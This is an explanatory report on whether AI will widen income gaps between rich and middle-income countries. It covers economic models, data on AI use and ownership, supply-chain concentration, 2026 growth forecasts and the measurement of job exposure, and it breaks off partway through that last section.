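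The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) finds that developing economies other than China and India are on course to lose nearly a decade of convergence, and attributes this to a series of shocks that includes the current energy crisis. China and India are the main exceptions, and about two-fifths of the people in low- and middle-income countries live there, so the record looks much better for the average person than for the average country. Convergence could resume if the shocks pass.

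### Factory jobs that peaked early

The route that South Korea and China took has also become harder to follow. As countries grow richer, the share of their workers in manufacturing usually rises and then falls. Rodrik asked whether it now starts to fall sooner. He used data on 42 rich and poor countries from about 1950 to 2012 and measured manufacturing in three ways: its share of employment, its share of output at current prices, and its share of output at constant prices. In simplified form, he estimated

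manufacturing share = effect of income + effect of population + country effect + period effect

The country effect accounts for lasting differences such as geography. The period effect shows whether countries have less manufacturing than countries of the same income and population had in the past.

After 2000, manufacturing's share of employment in the average country was 11.7 percentage points lower than in a country with the same income and population in the 1950s. Its share of output at constant prices was lower by less, between 3.5 and 5.9 points. Manufacturing employment in Britain, Sweden and Italy peaked when income per person was around $14,000, in 1990 dollars. In India and many African countries it seems to have peaked at about $700. Rodrik identified these peaks by eye, but in a statistical comparison, too, employment has peaked since 1990 at about a third of the earlier income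 level. He calls this premature deindustrialisation.

Asian countries largely escaped deindustrialisation, as did strong exporters of manufactured goods elsewhere, while Latin America was hit hardest. In a separate set of 40 mainly rich countries, nearly all the manufacturing jobs lost were low-skilled. Tregenna and Andreoni, in *Deindustrialisation reconsidered*, add that some branches of manufacturing do not follow the rise-and-fall pattern, so individual branches can differ greatly from the average.

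Rodrik gives technology the larger part in rich countries and trade the larger part in poorer ones. When factories in a large rich economy become more productive, their goods become cheaper, but people do not buy enough extra goods to keep all the workers busy. A small country can sell its extra output abroad at the world price, so better technology in its own factories should create jobs there. In Rodrik's model, manufacturing's share of jobs in such a country rises only if

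productivity growth in manufacturing − productivity growth elsewhere > fall in the relative world price of manufactured goods

Suppose productivity grows by 4 percent a year in a country's factories and 1 percent elsewhere. If the world price of manufactured goods falls by 2 percent a year relative to other prices, manufacturing gains workers, but if it falls by 4 percent, manufacturing loses them, even though factory productivity grows at the same rate in both cases.

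The effects of trade and technology are hard to separate, because prices fall partly due to technology in other countries. Rodrik infers that trade played the larger role from the pattern of which countries lost manufacturing, but does not measure how much each cause contributed. The version published in 2016 names both. Still, the model shows how a country can lose factory jobs because of technology used elsewhere. Competition among poorer countries also matters. Rodrik finds that the rise of Asian exporters reduced manufacturing output more in other developing countries than in rich ones.

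### What middle-income countries have to lose

Cheap, capable labour gave South Korea and China something to sell before they had much technology of their own. Other advantages can also help a country catch up. Chile became a high-income country in 2012, when mining still provided about half its exports, and Poland benefited greatly from joining the European Union. But few countries have Chile's copper or a rich neighbouring union willing to admit them, while nearly all poor countries have people willing to work for low wages.

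Low wages also gave companies time to learn. Korean companies spent roughly two decades learning from licensed technology before the government began supporting original research, and customers put up with inexperienced suppliers partly because they were cheap. If a machine in Ohio could have sewn a shirt for less than a worker in Seoul, many of those companies would have had no orders to learn from. In 2021, Patel and colleagues named labour-saving technology as one of the developments that could end convergence, and AI could be such a technology for call centres.

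Faster progress in rich countries can help poorer ones. The economist Paul Krugman, whom Patel and colleagues quote, points out that it leaves latecomers more to copy. Japan grew faster after the Second World War than the countries that had caught up with Britain in the 19th century, South Korea grew faster than Japan, and China grew faster still. But all of these countries could pay for foreign technology with exports and had time to master it.

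Countries differ in how much of this advantage they still have. Viet Nam and Bangladesh sell a lot of factory labour, and the Philippines sells office work, so all three could lose existing jobs. Brazil has already lost many of its manufacturing jobs. Much of Africa never had many, and would lose the chance to follow the same path.

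## The first economic models of AI and poorer countries, 2017 to 2021

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, warnings about AI and poorer countries often concerned factories. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had run Google's business in China, gave a well-known warning in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. He expected companies to build automated factories near their customers in large markets, ending the cheap-labour advantage that had helped East Asia out of poverty. He also expected AI profits to collect in the United States and China, because a company with more users gathers more data, improves its product and attracts still more users. In a 2017 newspaper article, he had suggested that many other countries might become economically dependent on one of these two countries, accepting aid in return for letting its AI companies profit from their people.

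Lee described how poorer countries could lose, but he had no model to show whether they would fall slightly behind or become poorer outright. Economists soon built such models.

### A model of robots and wages

One model came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, imagined a world of one advanced and one developing economy. Both can use the same technology, but the advanced economy gets more out of the same inputs, thanks to better institutions and other lasting advantages. The model's "robots" include software and anything else that does people's work. Output in each economy is

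Y = A · K^α · X^(1−α)

X = [e^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−e)^(1/σ) · (b·Z)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here A is general productivity, K is ordinary capital such as buildings, and X is the combined work of people and robots. L is the number of workers, Z the number of robots and b the productivity of each robot. The constants α and e set the weights of capital and of human labour. The most important number is σ, which measures how easily robots replace workers. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of a robot, firms raise the number of robots per worker by σ percent.

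Robots cost about the same everywhere, but wages do not, so firms in rich countries have more reason to use them. In the model,

robots per worker in the rich country ÷ robots per worker in the poor country = (rich-country wage ÷ poor-country wage)^σ

If wages are 10 times higher in the rich country, it has 10 times as many robots per worker when σ is 1 and 1,000 times as many when σ is 3.

Alonso and colleagues modeled the AI revolution as a doubling of b in both economies. They set income per person in the advanced economy at 15 times that in the developing one, roughly the ratio between the United States and low-income countries, and assumed that robots initially earn 4 percent of the advanced economy's income. With σ at 3, they found that the advanced economy's income per person eventually rises by 39 percent. The other figures below come from solving the model's long-run equations with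 the same parameters. The middle column shows a country with a fifth of the advanced economy's income, closer to the position of many middle-income countries.

| Ease of replacing workers (σ) | Long-run gain, advanced economy | Gain, country with a fifth of its income | Gain, country with a fifteenth of its income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 14.5% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 39% | 1.3% | 0.15% |

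When σ is 3, the income ratio between the richest and poorest of these countries widens from 15 to almost 21, and a ratio of 5 widens to nearly 7. The poorest country gains little because robots initially account for only about 0.02 percent of its income, so doubling their productivity adds little. No country becomes poorer in the long run, so the poorest country's loss is relative. When σ is 1, incomes do not diverge.

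The result therefore depends on σ, which Alonso and colleagues did not estimate rigorously. Among 43 countries in 2010, manufacturing industries that paid 1 percent more had about 1.65 percent more robots per worker. From this and similar data on changes over time, they suggested a value between 1.5 and 3. But rich countries may also have more robots because they make more cars, which would be little evidence of how easily robots replace workers. Wages also cannot have been the only influence on adoption. Middle-income countries' share of the world's industrial robots rose from about 5 percent in 2010 to almost 24 percent by 2016, mainly because China was buying them quickly.

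### Capital flows to the richer country

The developing economy can lose in absolute terms before it reaches its small long-run gain. Better robots make investment more profitable everywhere, especially where wages are high. If money can cross borders freely, savers in the developing economy lend to the advanced one. With σ at 3, the developing economy's stock of ordinary capital shrinks for a long time and its GDP falls. Wages drop in both economies, but drop further and recover more slowly in the developing one.

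The savers eventually do well because they collect interest from abroad, and the developing economy ends up consuming more than it produces. But the model treats each country as a single household, so the same people lose wages and collect interest. In a real country, many workers who lost wages would own no foreign assets.

A government could prevent the outflow by banning foreign investment. In the model, this protects the economy from most of the disruption, but its people lose almost all of the long-run gain in consumption.

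### Export prices fall

Alonso and colleagues then divided workers into two groups, in effect those with more than a secondary education and everyone else. The new production function is

Y = A · K^0.35 · S^0.30 · X^0.35

where S is skilled labour and X combines only unskilled workers and robots. Unskilled workers compete with robots inside X, so more robots can push their wages down. Skilled workers are outside X, and having more robots to work with makes each of them more productive, much as an engineer becomes more valuable when a factory buys more machines. The model assumes this pattern and does not explain it. Alonso and colleagues considered it plausible, citing research on broadband internet, and many economists at the time agreed.

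With σ still at 3, this change reduces the advanced economy's gain from 39 to 23 percent, because robots can now replace only some of its workers. In the model's solution, unskilled wages there fall by about 5 percent, while skilled wages rise by 23 percent.

The outlook for the developing economy gets worse when the model has two goods, one of which needs more skilled labour. Only 2 percent of the developing economy's workers are skilled, compared with 30 percent in the advanced economy, so it specialises in the good that needs less skill. Robots make that good cheaper to produce, so its price falls. This worsens the developing economy's terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to its imports). If robots replace unskilled workers easily enough, the developing economy's GDP falls permanently.

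A country can produce more and still become poorer. Suppose it makes 100 million shirts a year, keeps 40 million and exports 60 million at $10 each, earning $600 million to pay for imports. Better machines then raise its output to 105 million shirts, but automated factories abroad bring the world price down to $6. If the country still keeps 40 million shirts, it exports 65 million for $390 million and can buy 35 percent fewer imports. To pay for as many imports as before, it would have to export 100 million shirts, and so make 140 million. Foreign buyers gain from the lower price, and the world as a whole has more shirts.

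This is the most pessimistic of the IMF model's results, and it fits middle-income countries least well. Graduates make up far more than 2 percent of the workforce in Mexico and Viet Nam, and neither country depends on a single kind of good. Bangladesh, which relies heavily on clothing exports, is closer to the example.

### Why a whole country can lose

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, reached a similar conclusion by a more general argument. Anton Korinek studies the economics of AI, and Joseph Stiglitz is a Nobel laureate and former chief economist of the World Bank. They argue that better technology makes it possible for everyone to gain but does not ensure that everyone does. An invention lowers wages if employers want less labour at the old wage because of it. Investment can reverse the fall in the long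 run, provided interest rates do not rise, but they think AI could reduce the demand for labour even after investment has adjusted.

Labour is not the only thing that poorer countries sell. AI could also reduce the need for natural resources, for example by cutting waste in factories and transport. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, skilled labour L and natural resources N produce world output:

Y = L^γ · N^(1−γ)

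Resource exporters receive the share 1−γ of that output. Suppose they receive 10 percent of a world output of 100. If AI raises output by 20 percent, to 120, but reduces their share to 6 percent, their income falls by 28 percent, from 10 to 7.2. Their income falls whenever their share shrinks by a larger factor than output grows.

The rest of the world gains 22.8 in this example, so it could make up the exporters' loss of 2.8 and still be 20 better off. But there is no world government to tax the winners and compensate the losers, and national governments answer mainly to their own citizens. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore think entire countries could lose in absolute terms. They also say China's economy may have changed enough to put it among the winners.

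Their other concern is that a few companies in powerful countries will serve the whole world. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity*, a plain-language summary by Korinek and Stiglitz, explains this by contrasting software companies with village cobblers. The best cobbler in a village can mend only so many shoes, so a slightly worse one still finds customers. A software company can serve one more customer at almost no cost, so the best one can take nearly the whole market. Unlike Lee's argument about data, this one would hold even if every company had the same data. The argument is weaker for today's AI than for most software, because large models cost more to run and some are open-weight.

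Korinek and Stiglitz wanted governments to tax digital companies where their customers are, set a minimum tax on capital worldwide and perhaps create a joint competition authority. Poorer countries would get cheap or free use of patented technologies. Their governments would spend on education and infrastructure and look for growth in farming and in services such as health care and tourism, where Korinek and Stiglitz expected AI to replace people later. Alonso, Kothari and Rehman (2020), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Widen the Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations*, also advised developing countries to raise productivity and improve workers' skills, but thought no single policy would prevent divergence.

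The IMF economists calculated the size of the effects under particular assumptions, while Korinek and Stiglitz compared their warning to fire insurance, which people buy against a disaster that probably will not happen. Both groups expected unskilled workers to face the greatest danger.

### When AI reached offices first

Language models reversed that expectation because they affect office work more than manual work. This changes the IMF model's results, but not all in the same direction.

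Alonso and colleagues noted in their 2020 paper that if robots replaced skilled workers instead, the good that needs less skill would become relatively more expensive. A country that exports clothes would then gain, because each shirt would buy more foreign software or design work. A country that exports office work would lose, because the price of a call or a line of code would fall. The same technology could therefore improve the terms of trade of Bangladesh and worsen those of the Philippines. India exports large amounts of both goods and software, so its outcome would depend on which prices moved more.

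The first result, that high wages make automation more worthwhile, still applies. An American programmer costs several times as much as an Indian one, so replacing the American saves more. Rich countries also have more office workers to replace or assist. AI could therefore widen income gaps even while helping clothing exporters.

In an IMF model published after ChatGPT's release, the gap widens much less. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) estimated AI's effect on each region's productivity by multiplying three factors: how exposed its jobs are to AI, how well prepared it is (in infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation), and whether it has access to the technology. The paper then simulated the world economy over ten years, with a large productivity gain from AI in one scenario and a small one in another.

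| Region | GDP gain after ten years, high scenario | GDP gain, low scenario |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Other emerging economies, mainly in Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

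The "low-income" group includes Bangladesh and Nigeria, which the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income, so the bottom four rows all contain middle-income countries. Every region gains. If American income starts at 5 times that of an emerging Asian economy, the ratio would rise to about 5.1 in the high scenario, whereas it could reach nearly 7 in the 2020 model. This comparison is rough because the two models assume improvements of different sizes over different periods.

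The 2025 model by Cerutti and colleagues also leaves out AI replacing workers, which was the main concern behind the earlier models, and it has no unemployment. A call-centre job that AI could do counts as exposure, and more exposure always means a larger productivity gain. The finding that no region loses is therefore weak evidence that the Philippines, for example, is safe.

The model is more useful for comparing policies. If export restrictions or a shortage of chips halved the benefit of AI to emerging economies other than China, the average gain for those economies and low-income countries would fall by about 1 percentage point. If every emerging economy in the Asian group became as well prepared as Malaysia, the best prepared of them, the group's gain would rise from 3.0 to roughly 3.8 percent, assuming that gains grow in proportion to preparedness, but would still be well below the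 American gain.

In the 2025 model, capital no longer flows towards the rich countries either. AI helps them most in services that they rarely export, such as health care and education. These services become cheaper, the rich countries' currencies weaken, and their other exports sell better abroad. This improves their trade balances by more than their extra spending on AI worsens them. The 2020 result was the opposite, with developing countries financing the robots. But in a newer IMF model of Asia, AI again makes capital more expensive for developing countries. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) concludes that these countries adopt AI later and that more expensive capital slows their growth at first. The divergence is temporary in the model but could last a long time.

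Estimates of the eventual gap between developed and developing economies depend on when they are made. In an Asian Development Bank model reported in UzDaily's *Asia AI Divide*, AI adds 0.6 to 2.1 percentage points to growth in developed Asian and Pacific economies by 2030, and 0.5 to 1.5 points by 2040. The boost in developing economies is smaller, at about 0.2 to 1.8 points, but lasts longer. These ranges overlap widely, so some developing economies could still gain faster than developed ones.

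Education may affect how long a country stays behind. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) estimated that countries with better-educated populations took about 25 years on average to leave the group with the lowest productivity, while the others took about 65. Better education may not have caused the whole difference, since well-run countries tend to have both good schools and growing businesses. Imam and Temple think AI could narrow the gap if it made learning and adapting technology cheaper in weaker economies, but could widen it if it mainly helped skilled workers and capable firms.

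### Paying for imported AI

Two models from 2026 include job losses again and focus on Latin America. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models an economy in which about half of workers have informal jobs, without contracts or social insurance. Only formal businesses use AI, which they import. If AI replaces formal workers, cheaper AI reduces demand for them, and some of those who lose their jobs move into informal work. Cheaper AI creates formal jobs and raises wages if it makes formal workers more useful. The result again depends on a number like σ, and the model does not show which case applies in reality.

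Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, asks what happens when businesses that sell only at home use foreign AI. Suppose a Brazilian accounting firm pays an employee $40 for a job and then switches to a foreign AI agent that charges $25. The firm and its customers save $15. If the employee finds other work worth $40, Brazil is $15 better off. If the employee finds no work, Brazil is $25 worse off, because that money now goes abroad for work a Brazilian used to do.

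Brazil has to earn that $25 by exporting, and an accounting firm with local customers does not help it do that. An exporter that uses AI can pay for it by selling more abroad. The difference is large in Levy Yeyati's model, which uses Brazilian and Mexican data from 2014. When some people are already out of work because wages cannot fall further, more AI in Brazil's local services reduces the country's output, net of the cost of the imported AI, if AI suppliers keep as little as about 15 percent of the savings. This holds however cheap the AI is to run. In exporting industries, suppliers would have to keep about 66 percent to guarantee such a loss.

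In the model, if AI took over a quarter of the tasks in both local services and exporting industries, Brazil's output of tradable goods and services would have to grow by about 31 percent to keep national income from falling, and Mexico's by about 16 percent. Cheaper AI would produce some of this growth. With wages unchanged, a 10 percent fall in the cost of carrying out tasks would raise that output by about 16 percent in Brazil but only 3 percent in Mexico. Levy Yeyati had to infer this response from how income is divided between workers and owners, and Mexico's prospects look considerably better if its exporters respond more strongly. If export prices also fell, as in the shirt example, both countries would need still more growth.

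Consumers can gain even when national income falls, because local services become cheaper. If wages can adjust enough for everyone to find work, cheaper AI raises output at home instead of reducing it. Nobody yet knows how many tasks foreign AI has taken over in Brazil or Mexico, or how much of the savings its suppliers keep, so Levy Yeyati works out the results for a range of values for both.

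## Who uses AI and who owns it, 2022 to 2026

Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, about half of its traffic came from middle-income countries, according to the World Bank. Steam power and electricity, by contrast, took decades to reach most of these countries. Ownership of AI has spread far less than its use, and the companies that make the chips, run the data centres and train the leading models are nearly all in the United States, China and a few rich economies.

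### Who uses AI

Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic, but they have far more people than high-income countries. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, does not offer it in China, so nearly all of this traffic must have come from the other middle-income countries, which have about 4.6 billion people. High-income countries have about 1.4 billion. If almost all the remaining traffic came from them, they used ChatGPT about three times as much per person.

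World Bank figures for April 2025 count users instead of visits. Nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted AI. Among middle-income countries, the share was 5.8 percent in the upper group and 4.7 percent in the lower one, while low-income countries reached only 0.7 percent. The gap is wider across whole populations because a smaller share of people in poorer countries are online. Suppose 90 percent of people in a high-income country use the internet, and 60 percent in a lower-middle-income country. At these rates, about 22.5 percent of the first population and 2.8 percent of the second would use AI. The ratio would be about 8 to 1, compared with about 5 to 1 among internet users.

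Businesses seem closer to parity. The World Bank finds that AI adoption among firms in developing countries has surged and now matches the US rate, but that developing countries still lag, especially in more complex uses. Both findings can be true if many firms have tried AI but few rely on it. A shop that asks a chatbot to write an advertisement and a bank that uses AI to check every loan application both count as adopters. With earlier technologies, too, poorer countries fell behind mainly in how intensively they used them.

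Developing countries have fewer jobs in which today's AI is useful, but according to the World Bank this explains only part of their lag in using AI. Firms there mostly blame a lack of knowledge and high costs. Programmers have come closest to catching up. Middle-income countries are only slightly behind high-income ones in AI-related activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

### Anthropic's usage index

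AI companies can see where their customers are, and some publish the results. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, analysed a million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by the American company Anthropic. They calculated an index for each country:

usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the working-age population

An index of 1 means that a country's share of Claude use equals its share of the working-age population in the comparison. India accounted for 7.2 percent of use, second to the United States with 21.6 percent. But India's index was only 0.27, which implies that it had about 27 percent of that population.

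| Country | Income group | Usage index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | High | 7.0 |
| Singapore | High | 4.6 |
| Australia | High | 4.1 |
| South Korea | High | 3.7 |
| Canada | High | 2.9 |
| Indonesia | Upper-middle | 0.36 |
| India | Lower-middle | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | Lower-middle | 0.20 |

By this measure, working-age people in Singapore used Claude 17 times as much as those in India and 23 times as much as those in Nigeria. These ratios are much larger than the World Bank's, partly because they compare individual countries instead of averages for income groups.

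The index also covers only one company's customers. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, and the data exclude someone in Lagos who uses only ChatGPT or a free Chinese model. Programming made up 36 percent of conversations, so countries with many programmers probably score higher than they would on a broader measure. The country figures also leave out businesses that connect their own software to Claude, which could matter a good deal for India's outsourcing firms. These limits make the index a poor measure of the exact size of the gap in AI use. But it rises strongly with national income, as the World Bank's adoption rates do, and that agreement makes the general pattern more credible.

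Uses of Claude also varied by country. Programming accounted for more than half of use in India, against about a third worldwide, while countries with high use did more with it in education, science and business. Even after allowing for the mix of tasks, people in low-use countries were more likely than those in high-use countries to hand Claude a whole task rather than work through it with Claude. Nobody has established why. Appel and colleagues warn that if high-use countries also gain more productivity, AI could undo the economic convergence of recent decades.

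### Chips and minerals

Selling AI to the world requires a long chain of suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each part of this chain was as of July 2026. The measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge whether a few companies dominate a market:

index = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one supplier's percentage share of the market. Four companies with 25 percent each give an index of 2,500. If one of them grows to 70 percent and the others shrink to 10 percent each, the index rises to 5,200. A market with a single supplier has an index of 10,000. American authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. The last column below shows 10,000 divided by the index, which is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index.

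| Part of the supply chain | Largest suppliers | Index | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1 |
| Joining processors and memory into one unit | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-speed memory | Largest company, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip-design software | Three companies, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud services | Three companies, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
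| Use of frontier models | Largest company, 19% | About 1,150 | 8.7 |

The scores are highest for the physical equipment. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two South Korean companies and one American company make all the high-speed memory. One company supplies about 86 percent of the specialised processors that run AI, and Taiwan makes 92 percent of the most advanced chips. No middle-income country controls any of these steps.

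China controls several of the minerals that go into the equipment. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and refines 79 percent of its cobalt, although most of the ore is mined in the Democratic Republic of Congo. These minerals are a tiny part of a chip's cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost, doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by only 0.1 percent. A country that controls the supply can therefore do far more damage by withholding the metal than by charging more for it.

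Akimitsu argues that this concentration results from where countries built refineries, not from geology, since mining is less concentrated than refining and gallium is a by-product of common aluminium ores. Other countries could build refineries too. For Congo, refining its own cobalt would probably be a more realistic way to enter the AI supply chain than making chips.

### Data centres and cloud services

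Large American technology companies expected to spend about $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to the World Bank. Few governments could match that. By comparison, the 770 million people in low-income countries have a combined income of at most about $900 billion. The United States and China account for 57 percent of the data centres built since 2024, according to an IMF estimate cited in IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026).

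The location of AI computing capacity may change somewhat. The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, expects the United States to keep its lead but notes large planned expansions in Asia and the Middle East. Access to electricity could affect where companies build. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, according to Akimitsu. This delay gives countries with spare power something to offer.

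A foreign-owned data centre in a middle-income country may bring construction work, a few permanent jobs and some tax revenue, while its profits go to a cloud company abroad. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud companies, together hold 63 percent of the market. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva (2026), points out in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that the big cloud companies also invest in the developers of frontier models, which then buy computing capacity from them. The market's concentration index of 1,410, which suggests reasonable competition, does not reflect these ties because it treats cloud services and AI models as separate markets.

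### Models and applications

The low score for frontier models, 1,150, may understate how concentrated the whole market is. Akimitsu took the market shares from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch easily between models from different companies. Its users are therefore likely to use models from many companies. The data also exclude use of the ChatGPT app.

Frontier model releases are much more concentrated by country than by company. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample and American organisations released 68. These shares give a concentration index of just over 4,000, compared with 5,000 for an even split between two countries. The index was 5,539 for the first seven months of 2026, though only 23 models came out in that period. A customer in Brazil can therefore choose among a dozen developers but in most cases has to buy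 from China or the United States.

Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. This helps middle-income countries, but the World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. It warns that today's favourable conditions may not last. If developers stop publishing new models openly, the wide use of current ones will do little for countries that need the next generation.

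Applications, the products that use a model in settings such as a clinic or an accounting firm, are the easiest part of the chain to enter because they require knowledge of local customers more than chips. Akimitsu calculates no index for them, and with thousands of small products, any index would depend on how one defined each market. The World Bank reports that AI-related exports and start-up activity are growing in low- and middle-income countries, but that only a few firms capture the value.

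### Who was gaining by late 2026

Georgieva distinguishes two ways AI can raise growth. At present, companies are raising demand by buying equipment and putting up buildings, and the gains go mainly to the United States and the Asian countries that supply the hardware. Later, AI could make workers more productive and add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade. A country can miss the first kind of gain and still receive the second, so the growth figures for 2026 are a poor guide to who will benefit in the long run.

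The October 2026 edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) describes a divided world economy. According to IANS, the IMF expects two rich economies, Taiwan and South Korea, to grow by 10.7 percent and 3.3 percent in 2026, with South Korea up from 1.1 percent the year before. But the IMF also expects growth of 8.4 percent in Viet Nam and 5.2 percent in Malaysia, and says that several South-East Asian economies are benefiting from data centres and demand for technology. In July, it named Malaysia, Thailand, South Korea and Taiwan as the leading exporters of AI hardware. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reports that growth in these four economies beat the IMF's first-quarter forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while growth in the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points.

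Mexico is another large supplier. *Trade in AI-Related Products*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, found that American imports of goods for building and running AI infrastructure had grown by 73 percent since 2023, while imports of everything else had grown by 3 percent. Mexico and Taiwan together accounted for about half of all American trade in AI-related goods.

Figures like these can exaggerate what an exporter earns. Suppose a Mexican factory imports $90 worth of chips and other parts and exports a finished server for $100. The statistics record $100 of exports, but only $10 is income from the work done in Mexico. Imported parts inflated Dongguan's export figures in the same way.

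This is also why rankings of AI exporters disagree. Allianz Trade's *How AI is rewiring global trade* puts China first, with 18 percent of world trade in AI-related goods, followed by Taiwan with 12 percent and Hong Kong with 11 percent. The IMF looks only at computing hardware and subtracts imports from exports. By that measure, Taiwan and South Korea supply 62 percent, and China is one of the two main buyers.

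The gains may also be temporary. The IMF found that trade in AI hardware had grown mostly because prices rose, not because countries shipped more. Exporters' terms of trade have therefore improved, as oil producers' do when oil is expensive, and a fall in prices would reverse the benefit. The IMF already expects Taiwan's growth to drop to 4.3 percent in 2027. It also warns that investment could slow sharply if AI is less profitable than companies hope.

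Many other countries are doing badly. Only 32 economies account for 95 percent of world growth in the October forecast, down from 54 in April, and the IMF lowered its forecasts for about 47 percent of economies, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). War in the Middle East, rather than AI, accounts for much of this. The IMF expects Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3 percent because the war has disrupted oil production and shipping. The countries in the most difficult position import their energy and sell little to the technology industry, so they have higher fuel bills and no hardware boom to offset them. Georgieva adds that AI's demand for energy is pushing prices up further, according to Kurtenbach's *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt* (2026).

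India may be doing well mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Georgieva lists it among the countries that benefit from the boom, but the IMF's forecast attributes its growth to domestic demand and a strong service sector, not chip exports.

### Whether unequal starting points will widen the gaps

In December 2025, the United Nations Development Programme argued in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) that countries are entering the AI era from such different positions that the same technology could widen the gaps between them. Schellekens (2025), in *The Next Great Divergence*, traces this risk to differences in capability and vulnerability. Rich countries have the infrastructure and skills to make good use of AI, while in Asia and the Pacific only a quarter of city dwellers and fewer than a fifth of rural people can use basic spreadsheet functions. Governments in rich countries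 can also pay to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI, whereas Viet Nam and the Philippines have less money to do so.

How much a country gains from AI also depends on what it produces. Schellekens cites productivity gains of 3 to 5 percent in finance but less than 1 percent in farming. If AI raised productivity by 4 percent in modern services and 0.5 percent in everything else, a country with 80 percent of its economy in modern services would gain 3.3 percent, while a country with 40 percent would gain 1.9 percent, even if both adopted AI equally well.

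Schellekens accepts that AI might let poorer countries skip stages of development, but expects the forces driving countries apart to be stronger. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Schellekens acknowledges that predictions about technology can be wrong, citing Thomas Edison's expectation that films would replace books. UNDP's own figures are consistent with a better outcome. Asia and the Pacific already have more than half of the world's AI users, and UNDP thinks AI could add about 2 percentage points to the region's annual growth. Viet Nam, one of the two countries that Schellekens identifies as vulnerable, is among the fastest-growing economies in the IMF's forecast for 2026. That growth gives the government more revenue to help workers, though it does not protect them from later automation.

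The World Bank's main reply is that a country can benefit from AI without owning any of it. How much of that benefit users keep depends on the price, which depends on how hard suppliers compete. The large number of rival models, many of them open-weight, helps keep prices down. Near-monopolies in chipmaking push prices up, because chips are part of the cost of every answer a model gives. Users could also lose access if a foreign government ordered suppliers to cut them off.

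Cheap AI helps only the people who use it, however, and in April 2025 only about one in twenty internet users in lower-middle-income countries did. The World Bank expects AI to raise productivity much less in developing economies than in advanced ones if exposure and adoption stay at their current levels. It also finds that countries that use AI heavily often export goods and services to the AI industry. Good schools and reliable electricity may help countries do both. If so, a country that lacks them would struggle to gain enough from using AI to make up for the income it cannot earn from owning it.

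## What AI does to jobs and exports in middle-income countries, 2023 to 2026

Generative AI could automate about 4.5 percent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries and make a further 16.2 percent more productive, according to the World Bank (2026). In high-income countries, the figures are 14.2 percent and 18.7 percent. These figures describe what AI could do, not how many people have lost work. By late 2026, studies of India and China had found that employers were advertising fewer of the office jobs most open to automation, but India's largest IT companies were still adding staff.

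### How researchers measure exposure

The World Bank relies on an index by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, and a Polish research institute. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) describes the method. Researchers took nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations and scored how easily generative AI could do each one, using a survey of 1,640 workers, expert judgement and the output of AI models. They then calculated each occupation's average score and its standard deviation, which shows how much scores vary between tasks.

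A call-centre worker at a bank might have these scores, which are hypothetical:

| Task | Score (0 = AI cannot do it, 1 = AI can do it fully) |
|---|---|
| Answer routine questions | 0.8 |
| Look up and update customer records | 0.8 |
| Write a summary of each call | 0.8 |
| Help customers open accounts | 0.7 |
| Settle unusual complaints | 0.4 |

average = (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.4) ÷ 5 = 0.70

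standard deviation = √[(3 × 0.1² + 0² + 0.3²) ÷ 5] ≈ 0.15

The average is high and the scores are fairly similar, so AI could do most of this job. A teacher might score 0.8 for preparing materials, 0.7 for keeping records and 0.6 for marking, but only 0.2 for explaining things in class and 0.1 for keeping order. These scores average 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.28. AI could do much of the paperwork but could not run the classroom, so it is more likely to help teachers than replace them.

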